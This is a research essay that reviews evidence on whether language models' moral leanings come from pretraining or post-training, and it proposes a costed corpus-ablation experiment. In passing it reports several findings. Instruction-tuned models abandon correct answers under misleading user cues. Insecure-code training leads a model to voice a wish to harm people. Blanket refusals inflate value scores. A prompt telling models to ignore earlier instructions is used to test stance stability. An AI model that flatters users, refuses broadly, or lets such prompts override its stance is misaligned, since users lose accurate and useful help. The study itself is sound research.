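All of the researchers' own runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the gap at the start of training could include the effects of Meta's and Google's earlier post-training. The evidence that the gap began in pretraining is a matching pattern in the base models' word probabilities. The values are also only loosely related to moral theory, since a utilitarian could name either love or freedom as the greatest thing. The study does show that a base model's leaning can reach an assistant through the assistant's own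 parameters and through the judge that grades its answers.

### Why a difference between base models doesn't identify the text

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, to separate the influence of the base model from that of the instruction data. They scored every version on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Versions with the same base model had more similar biases than versions with the same instruction data. The main runs trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have preserved the base models' biases, but fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

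Some habits seem to arise mainly in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never give up a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. In a model with published intermediate stages, the rate of such switches rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after instruction tuning.

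Even when a tendency comes from the base model, its training text is only one possible cause. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training method as well as in their corpora. Llama's and Gemma's developers also made separate choices about which pages to collect, how to filter them and how often to repeat them. Their training texts therefore differ in thousands of ways, and the reward-model study gives no reason to favour any one of them as the cause of the difference in values. The ten reward models come from only two families, so for this purpose the sample size is two.

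Even text that expresses no values might shape a model's moral outlook. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on survey answers until some sided with one social group, such as Democrats, and others with its counterpart, such as Republicans. These models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. With every test and every type of small model, the smaller models differed on the opinion questions in the same direction as the original models, even though their training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

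Pretraining corpora now contain text from earlier assistants, so something similar could happen in pretraining. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Alibaba used its Qwen2 assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A moral leaning in the Qwen2.5 base model could therefore have come from Qwen2's post-training, through text that never mentions charity or trolley problems. Liu and colleagues trained their small models only on the teachers' answers, so it is unclear whether such a leaning would survive dilution in trillions of tokens.

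### Representing a moral idea and favouring a theory

Base models learn to recognise moral ideas before post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned counterparts. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, much like the trait directions that Kowal and colleagues used to score training data. If the direction captures care, Reddit posts that people labelled as being about care should lie further along it than comparison posts.

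They did so for every foundation in every base model, though the weakest cases were only slightly better than chance. The researchers also used whichever layer gave the clearest separation, which makes the result look stronger. Post-training changed how distinct the foundations were, but the direction depended on the model family. Care became easier to separate in the smaller Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, while all five foundations became harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model. The largest Llama hardly changed. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training reorganizes a moral structure that already formed during pretraining.

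A model can represent a moral idea without favouring it. In the study's other main experiment, adding a foundation's direction to a model's activity made it agree more with questionnaire statements about that foundation, and subtracting the direction made it agree less. The effect was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The same direction can therefore support either endorsing care or dismissing it, and a model would need it to write speeches for both villainous and virtuous characters.

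The foundations also don't correspond to moral theories. Someone who would push one person to their death to save five and someone who would refuse can both be responding to harm, so we can't infer from a clear representation of care which of them a model would side with. If utilitarian essays help a model form the idea of weighing lives against each other, that idea probably survives post-training, since the instruction-tuned models still had all these concepts, but the model's readiness to act on it could change completely.

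### What instruction and preference data change

Opinions on contested topics can change quickly in post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) questioned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during post-training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When the researchers tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 15 points.

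The difference matches the data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People generally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions. An assistant could learn to give impartial charity advice in the same unplanned way if the example answers happened to favour measured comparisons of evidence over personal loyalties.

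Training on two popular preference datasets then changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, though one method raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points, close to the largest shift just described. They attribute the general stability to the preference pairs, in which the better and worse answers usually took similar stances and differed in style. When they wrote pairs with opposite stances, one common method strongly amplified the model's existing leaning if the pairs favoured it, but only partly reversed that leaning if they favoured the other side.

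Preference training had a larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* used 43,960 queries, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A judge model rated how far the answer favoured each value, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the ratings into a ranking. The ranking changed a great deal during instruction tuning and preference training, less during an earlier round of tuning on worked reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. That last result may not apply to other assistants, because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only verifiable answers. Using a reward model at this stage might change the ranking more.

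### Refusals can look like values

Some of the changes in Olmo's ranking of values may reflect how often the model refuses requests. Safety-related values rose during instruction tuning, which included examples written to teach safe behaviour, and fell again during preference training. But for some values, the top-rated answer is usually a refusal. A model that refuses to help someone copy protected material scores as respecting intellectual property, even if it simply refuses every request that looks risky. In the same evaluation, Claude models tended to rank such values highly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low.

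The researchers therefore wrote a second set of queries that gave models little reason to refuse. Safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, so refusals didn't fully explain the pattern. A broader tendency towards caution could also move dozens of values at once, and counting each as a separate change would exaggerate how much the model's outlook had shifted.

The same problem arises with moral dilemmas, as GPT-4o's refusals in Himmelreich's trolley test showed. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found related biases in models that do answer. The models favoured inaction in dilemmas more strongly than people did, and most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases come from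 turning a model into a chatbot.

Declining to push someone off a footbridge is an inaction and, in the usual wording, also a "no". A bias toward inaction and a bias toward answering "no" would therefore both make a model look more deontological on the dilemma that best separates deontology from consequentialism. Together with Samway and colleagues' comparison of models before and after preference training, this strengthens the case that much of the models' reluctance to harm comes from post-training. There is no comparable evidence about where their impartial charity advice comes from.

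### How easily later training removes a leaning

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can undo an earlier leaning. They tuned 11 copies of a Llama base model on different mixtures of the answers that most Democrats and most Republicans had given to survey questions. The copies' answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of instruction tuning, on an even mixture, could bring any copy back to agreeing about equally with each party. Preference training on the same even mixture changed their leanings little. It brought an extreme copy back to the middle only when the preference data contained a clear majority of answers from the other party.

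A leaning can still affect a model after it stops showing in the model's answers. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. Models that had been neutral throughout changed their answers on 58% of the questions where they could. Models that had once leaned clearly to one side, before a second round of training made them neutral again, did so on only 5 to 7%. An ordinary opinion survey would have found both kinds of model equally neutral. By analogy, two assistants could give the same answers to every dilemma and still differ, because of their pretraining, in how they respond when a user argues with them. But the leanings in this experiment came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and the researchers did not measure the base models' views beforehand, so the results may not apply to views that a model absorbed over trillions of tokens.

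Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied a value introduced before post-training. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals, and tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. A judge model scored the answers to questions involving animals.

| Stage | Animal-compassion score, English | Score, other languages |
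|---|---|---|
| After midtraining | 60% | 39% |
| Then helpfulness examples | 36% | 23% |
| Then coding examples | 65% | 49% |

Short runs of reinforcement learning lowered the English score further, to 15% with helpfulness data and 30% with coding data, though the two runs also used different reward models. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes more because it draws on the same parts of the model as moral judgment, while coding mostly uses other parts, but they did not look inside the models to check.

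A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness examples made the model worse in general. They came from Dolly, a dataset with known quality problems, and training on them lowered the model's score on the test's control questions from 56% to 22%, while training on coding examples raised it to 78%. Results were unstable on a second test, which covered moral reasoning about a wider range of subjects. The coding-trained model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness-trained model in one run on 67 English scenarios, but only 2.8 points higher on the English part of a multilingual run, which also had 67 scenarios.

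The comparison also didn't include a copy of Llama trained without the compassion documents. Some of the 60% must come from concern for animals that the original model already had, so we can't tell from the drop to 36% what share of the midtrained compassion disappeared. The effect of 3,000 documents at the end of training may also be unusually easy to override, as the midtraining-only results of Tice and colleagues suggest.

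### Choosing among characters

The persona selection account gives a reason why both stages might be necessary. In the full version by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, post-training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. Each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the example answer is something a careless or malicious person would write, the Assistant becomes more like that person in other ways too. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can also lead it to express a wish to harm people.

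In its strictest form, the account treats post-training as an application of Bayes's rule:

**odds of a character after training = odds before × how much better that character explains the examples**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model can answer a broad question about giving in the style of two writers. One favours causes close to home and the other compares charities by their results. The base model has a 5% probability of answering like the second writer, which is odds of 1 to 19. Post-training then uses examples about medicine, coding and travel, written in careful prose that cites evidence. Together, these examples are 40 times as probable from the second writer as from the first. The odds rise to 40 to 19, a probability of 68%, although no example mentioned charity.

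| Comparative writing about charities in the corpus | Chance of a comparative answer before post-training | Chance after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 5% | 68% |
| Mostly removed | 0.05% | 2% |

In this example, no fixed percentage of the outlook comes from pretraining, because either removing the writing from the corpus or skipping post-training would almost eliminate the comparative answers. A tendency could therefore depend on a particular part of the corpus even if the base model rarely showed it. A researcher who tested only the base model, found comparative answers 5% of the time and attributed the rest to post-training would miss that the rest also depended on the writing.

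The account also implies that if a model learned about comparing charities mainly from effective altruists, an Assistant that resembles them in its advice about money should also resemble them on other subjects, such as animal welfare or the value of future generations. Trammell's results fit this only partly, since the models seldom mentioned animals. The character may instead be a generic professional. Anthropic cites research on several models in which the Assistant's internal representation lay close to those of helpful professionals, along a direction that already existed in the base models. Such a professional might recommend GiveWell without sharing the rest of the movement's views.

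Selection would also change how to interpret the compassion experiment. When a farmer asked how to manage wild horses, the model tuned on helpfulness data listed permits and the cost of culling per head but didn't mention ethics. A brisk technical adviser might reply the same way. If post-training had merely selected that character, the compassion would still be in the model, and a different prompt might bring it back. Seawell and colleagues suggest that the training may have suppressed the values without destroying them, but they did not test this.

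Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is or whether it will hold as developers do more post-training. The strict Bayesian version seems too strong even to its proponents, and one of their own experiments is evidence against it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it tends to avoid. Although the model was predicting the user's next words rather than speaking as the Assistant, it gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model had no such bias, so post-training had changed the model's predictions about the coin as well as the character it plays.

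## What experiment would answer the question directly?

A direct test would train copies of one model on corpora that differ only in how much consequentialist and effective-altruist writing they contain. Every copy would then go through the same post-training, and the researcher would compare their answers to moral questions. This design mostly follows the experiment by Tice and colleagues on writing about AI. It adds repeated training runs, which they could not afford, and closer controls, because consequentialist and effective-altruist writing is much scarcer than writing about AI.

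### Choosing and checking the text

The text to remove consists of three slices:

- papers, textbook chapters and lecture notes on consequentialist ethics
- pages about ethics, giving and choice of career on effective-altruist websites
- retellings of either in newspapers, encyclopedias and general blogs

Retellings need their own slice because a model that was never trained on GiveWell's website could still learn GiveWell's recommendations from a newspaper profile. All three slices include critics' writing, which the main experiment should also remove because critics of utilitarianism usually explain the theory before attacking it.

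After a classifier has sorted the candidate documents found by web address and phrase, two people who know the field should label a few hundred of the flagged documents without seeing the classifier's decisions. Their labels would show how much unrelated text the classifier removes.

Measuring how much the classifier misses is harder. If one document in 20,000 belongs to the slices and the classifier misses a tenth of those, a person would have to read about 200,000 documents to find one miss. A more practical check is to run the classifier on texts known to belong, such as ethics course readings that weren't used to build it. If it flags 270 out of 300, it catches about 90% of such texts, give or take 3 points. It will probably do worse on casual blog posts, so the check should include some.

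### The training arms

Each version of the corpus is an *arm* of the experiment. To calculate the shares below, we assume for illustration that the three slices naturally make up 0.02% of the tokens.

| Arm | Share of the slices | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 0.02% | Baseline for the other arms |
| Slices removed | 0% | Whether the existing writing contributes to the full-corpus model's answers |
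| Similar text removed | 0.02% | Whether removing an equal amount of other writing has the same effect |
| Deontological writing substituted | 0% | Whether the moral view matters, or just the presence of moral philosophy |
| Slices added, in three doses | 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% | Whether such writing can produce the answers, and how much it takes |

Every arm should have the same number of training tokens. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with repeated documents from the remaining text. Isonuma and Titov (2024) explain in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* that a model trains for less time if the corpus shrinks, so a large dataset can look influential just because of its size. They trained a small model without each of eight datasets in turn, always for the same number of steps, and measured the effect on toxic, biased and untruthful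 text. That is a close precedent for removing a whole slice, but in one of their two set-ups each dataset was an eighth of the corpus, which is more than 600 times the share assumed here.

Isonuma and Titov also tested a method that needs less computation, which makes a trained model unlearn one dataset. When the datasets were equal in size, its estimates of each dataset's effect correlated with those from retraining at 0.31 to 0.74, depending on the test. A researcher could use it to decide which slices to study first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace retraining.

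The similar text should match the slices in length and genre, so that forum posts replace forum posts and academic papers replace academic papers. Otherwise, the slices might seem influential only because they contain more argument than an average web page.

Deontological replacements for the academic papers would be easy to find, but there may be no comparable collection of forum posts about duties and rights. A language model could rewrite the effective-altruist posts to argue from duties. The rewriting would also introduce the model's own style and moral leanings, so the same model should paraphrase the original posts for the comparison arm. Editing training documents has worked for gender bias. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, then repeated a short stretch of pretraining. The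 swap reduced the bias in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

The experiment sets doses as shares of the corpus because including a whole website in a small training run can exaggerate its weight. The illustrative forum would be 0.3% of a 100-billion-token corpus, 60 times its share of a 6-trillion-token one, so a researcher using the smaller corpus should include only a sample of the forum in the baseline. High doses can require repeating documents. If only 500 million tokens of suitable text exist, a 1% dose in a 500-billion-token corpus would require repeating each document about ten times, and the model might memorise the documents instead of learning from them.

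A small amount of text can still have an effect if it closely matches the test. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a model's training tokens with synthetic mathematics problems, and the model became significantly better at such problems. Essays on ethics would match a set of dilemmas much less closely.

### Testing before and after post-training

Each model should answer the questions twice, once as a base model and once after post-training. If the full-corpus model shows the pattern only after post-training, then post-training is at least part of the explanation. If the base models already show it whether or not their training data included the slices, ordinary text is the more likely source.

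The first test needs unfinished sentences for the base models to continue. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". It studies 14 models, including base models with as few as 1 billion parameters, and pairs its moral sentences with descriptive ones as controls. The proposed experiment would need similar controls, because training on philosophy papers might make a model more likely to write "justified" whatever the subject.

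Post-training data can also hide an effect. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. If some of the example answers recommend effective charities, perhaps because another company's assistant wrote them, they could restore what the filter removed from the pretraining data. The researcher should post-train each model twice, once with the standard examples and once without any that concern ethics or giving. If models with different pretraining data differed in their moral judgments only after the second kind of post-training, the consequentialist and effective-altruist texts would have an effect that standard post-training hides.

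### What to measure

The dilemmas must be new. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model's score rose by about one percentage point when the test questions and their answers appeared 4 times in its training data, and by 19 points when they appeared 144 times. The trolley problem has certainly appeared on the web far more than 144 times, so a model's answer to it may only repeat a discussion from the training data.

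Each new dilemma should have four versions, to separate concern for consequences from obedience to rules and from a general preference for doing nothing. This design follows the CNI model of moral judgment, a method from psychology that *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* cites. The table shows what three simple decision-makers would do.

| Version of the dilemma | Looks only at consequences | Looks only at rules | Always does nothing |
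|---|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids acting, but acting does more good than harm | Acts | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| A rule forbids acting, and acting does more harm than good | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| A rule requires acting, and acting does more good than harm | Acts | Acts | Does nothing |
| A rule requires acting, but acting does more harm than good | Does nothing | Acts | Does nothing |

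The footbridge dilemma belongs in the top row, where a rule-follower and a model that always does nothing give the same answer. The bottom two rows distinguish them.

The experiment should score impartial concern separately, using questions that involve no harmful act, such as whether to help one neighbour or two strangers abroad.

For charity choices, the prompts shouldn't name a cause or ask for the best one. A base model could continue a story about someone who inherits more money than she needs and decides to give some away. After post-training, the model could answer both a broad question like Trammell's and everyday ones, such as the one from the parent whose child has been in hospital. A difference on the broad question alone would favour the explanation that some prompts lead the model to draw on a small literature.

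The final measure is knowledge of moral theories. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses two large question sets from the ETHICS benchmark, one on deontology and one on utilitarianism. However, the utilitarian questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant, and a model could answer them without any knowledge of utilitarianism. It would be better to ask the model what a utilitarian would recommend in a new dilemma, and compare that answer with the model's own verdict. If removing the slices makes a model both less consequentialist and worse at the knowledge questions, the researcher can't tell whether it never learned the reasoning or learned it but doesn't apply it.

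Comparing six arms with the baseline on four outcomes requires 24 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The researcher should therefore name one main comparison in advance. The best choice is the difference in consequentialist verdicts between models trained on the full corpus and models trained on the corpus without the slices, after standard post-training.

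### How many runs each arm needs

Two models trained on the same text will still differ, because training starts from random values and usually takes the documents in a random order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of adding a stage of artificial text before pretraining, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The measured effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

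Nobody seems to have measured this variation for moral dilemmas, so the calculation below assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. That is fairly cautious, judging by results from other tests. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on a test with 10,000 questions and 2.2 points on one with 100. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 2 points for models with 1 billion parameters. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which concerns further training of a 4-billion-parameter base model, most values are between 1 and 3 points, but one is 6.9.

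If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *n* is the number of runs in each arm, then

**standard error of the difference = s × √(2/n)**

With five runs per arm, the standard error is 2.5 × √0.4, or about 1.6 points. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.4 points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold. Twenty runs per arm would halve both the standard error and the detectable difference. This calculation treats *s* as known, but if the researcher had to estimate it from five runs in each of two arms, the detectable difference would rise to about 5 points.

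Even a resolution of 4.4 points may be too coarse to detect the effect. Tice and colleagues filtered out more than 400 times this share of the text, and the gap after post-training was only 4 to 10 points.

Comparing models in pairs can reduce the noise. Dai and colleagues did this by giving each retrained model the same starting values and document order as its baseline. If the two results in each pair had a correlation of 0.5, five pairs could detect a difference of about 3.1 points. But the correlation may be weak. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training, which they attribute to how the work is divided among processors.

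Scores based on probabilities are also steadier than counts of verdicts. When Madaan and colleagues tested their models on social reasoning, the ratio of average score to run-to-run variation was 92 for accuracy and 387 for a probability score. The researcher should report both kinds of score.

A pilot study could replace the assumed 2.5 points with a measured value at almost no cost. Magnusson and colleagues have released models trained on 25 different corpora, including three complete training runs per corpus at 1 billion parameters, and anyone could test these models on the new dilemmas. One corpus is a version of Dolma without Reddit, where people often ask strangers to judge their behaviour, so the pilot would also give a first indication of whether removing a large source of everyday moral argument changes models' moral judgments.

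The researcher should also set a rule in advance for excluding runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of small models and found two outliers, both with sudden jumps in training loss. Excluding such runs is reasonable if the rule depends only on the loss and the researcher applies it before looking at any moral answers.

### What it would cost

Magnusson and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, one of Tice and colleagues' $40,000 runs took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take about 1/38 as many and, at the same efficiency, cost about $1,050.

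| Runs per arm | Standard error | Detectable difference | Seven arms, 1 billion parameters | Seven arms, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points | $22,000 | $0.8 million |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points | $37,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | $74,000 | $2.8 million |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points | $148,000 | $5.6 million |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs, post-training and the work of filtering the corpus. The money would be better spent on twenty runs for each of three arms (the full corpus, the corpus without the slices and the corpus without similar text) and five for each of the other four. These 80 runs would cost about $84,000 for the small model or $3.2 million for the larger one.

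Sharing runs with other projects could reduce the cost of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten unrelated experiments in a single training run, on subjects such as memorisation and privacy. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens and had little effect on the model's general performance. Two arms of the moral experiment couldn't share a run, because both would affect the same answers, but each arm could share its runs with studies of other subjects. Bordt and Pawelczyk also describe a way to check beforehand whether experiments would interfere with each other, by training an existing model further on the data for each one.

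Nadkarni and colleagues saved more computation by starting from a partly trained model and repeating only a few hundred training steps. This method would suit a pilot, but it tests only brief exposure at one point in training, and Tice and colleagues found that the timing of added text can greatly change its effect.

### What could mislead the researcher

The filter will leave some relevant text behind. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", in the stretch of training just before a model learned it. The models still scored 31 to 67 points higher on those facts than if they had always given the most common answer. Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, 17 to 44% of the documents. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that most facts survived the removal of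 their obvious sources. Impartial concern has no pair of names to search for, so it should be even harder to remove.

The same problem arises with attitudes. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained a small model on a billion tokens of web text. Filtering out toxic text with a classifier lowered a standard toxicity score only from 0.56 to 0.34. They suggest that filtered models may still learn from the toxic text that remains. In the proposed experiment, "slices removed" would likewise mean only that most of the recognisable text was gone.

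Filtering also changes the balance of the remaining text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes this in a study of grammar, where removing most ordinary questions gave a rare kind of question more weight among those left. Removing consequentialist writing would likewise give religious and rights-based writing a larger share of the moral text. That shift might make a model more deontological, and the arm without similar text would not control for it. Comparing different substitutes for the slices would help. If deontological essays and morally neutral philosophy had the same effect, the content of the replacement would probably not matter much.

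Removing one slice at a time failed in the invented example because slices A and B overlapped. Handling such overlap requires more arms. Three slices give eight possible combinations, two of which are already in the design. Five runs of each of the other six would cost about $32,000 with the small model. Testing whether two slices substitute for each other requires comparing four arms at once, which raises the smallest detectable effect to 6.3 points. The experiment could therefore detect the eight-point overlap in the invented example, but not a subtle one.

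Small models may be unable to take the test. The models of van der Wal and colleagues, which had up to 410 million parameters, did no better than guessing on the harder benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues found that even 7-billion-parameter models, after training on 210 billion tokens, scored close to chance on a broad knowledge test when they had to choose a lettered answer. They scored 37% when they could complete the text of the answer instead, against 25% for guessing. Before counting verdicts, the researcher should check that each model understands the dilemmas by asking it how many people are in danger and what each choice would do to them. If the 1-billion-parameter models fail this check, the researcher can still use them to test the filter, but only the larger models can answer the main question.

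An effect may also grow or disappear with model size. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, and they were right about 80% of the time on average. Results on a social-reasoning test were among the hardest to predict. Kirgis reports that as models become more capable, their moral ratings differ more from people's and from one another's. The researcher should therefore run the main comparison at several sizes. If the effect of removing the slices shrank steadily from 1 to 7 billion parameters, it would be unwise to assume that the effect exists in a leading commercial model.

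### What a null result would show

Suppose the full-corpus models give the consequentialist verdict 0.5 points more often than the models without the slices. With twenty runs in each arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.1 to 2.1 points, which would rule out a large effect under the conditions tested. With five runs, it would run from −2.6 to 3.6, so a modest effect would remain quite possible. Because "no significant difference" would describe both results, the researcher should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible, perhaps 3 points, and call the result null only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

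A null result also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect. One extra arm could include documents about an AI that gives consequentialist advice, modelled on the synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues. If even those documents didn't change the model's verdicts, the likely explanation would be that the test was insensitive or the model was too weak to learn from them.

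If adding the slices at 0.5% made consequentialist verdicts more common but removing them changed nothing, that would show that models of this size can reach the same verdicts without most of the recognisable consequentialist and effective-altruist writing. It would not show that the verdicts come from post-training, since the model could have learned them from ordinary text or from documents the filter missed. Removal might have no effect because the slices' natural share of 0.02% is too small to matter, or because other text already teaches the same thing. Removing the slices could also change charity recommendations even if it didn't change answers to dilemmas, because a model could learn to weigh lives from almost any part of the corpus and still depend on effective-altruist websites to recommend malaria nets.
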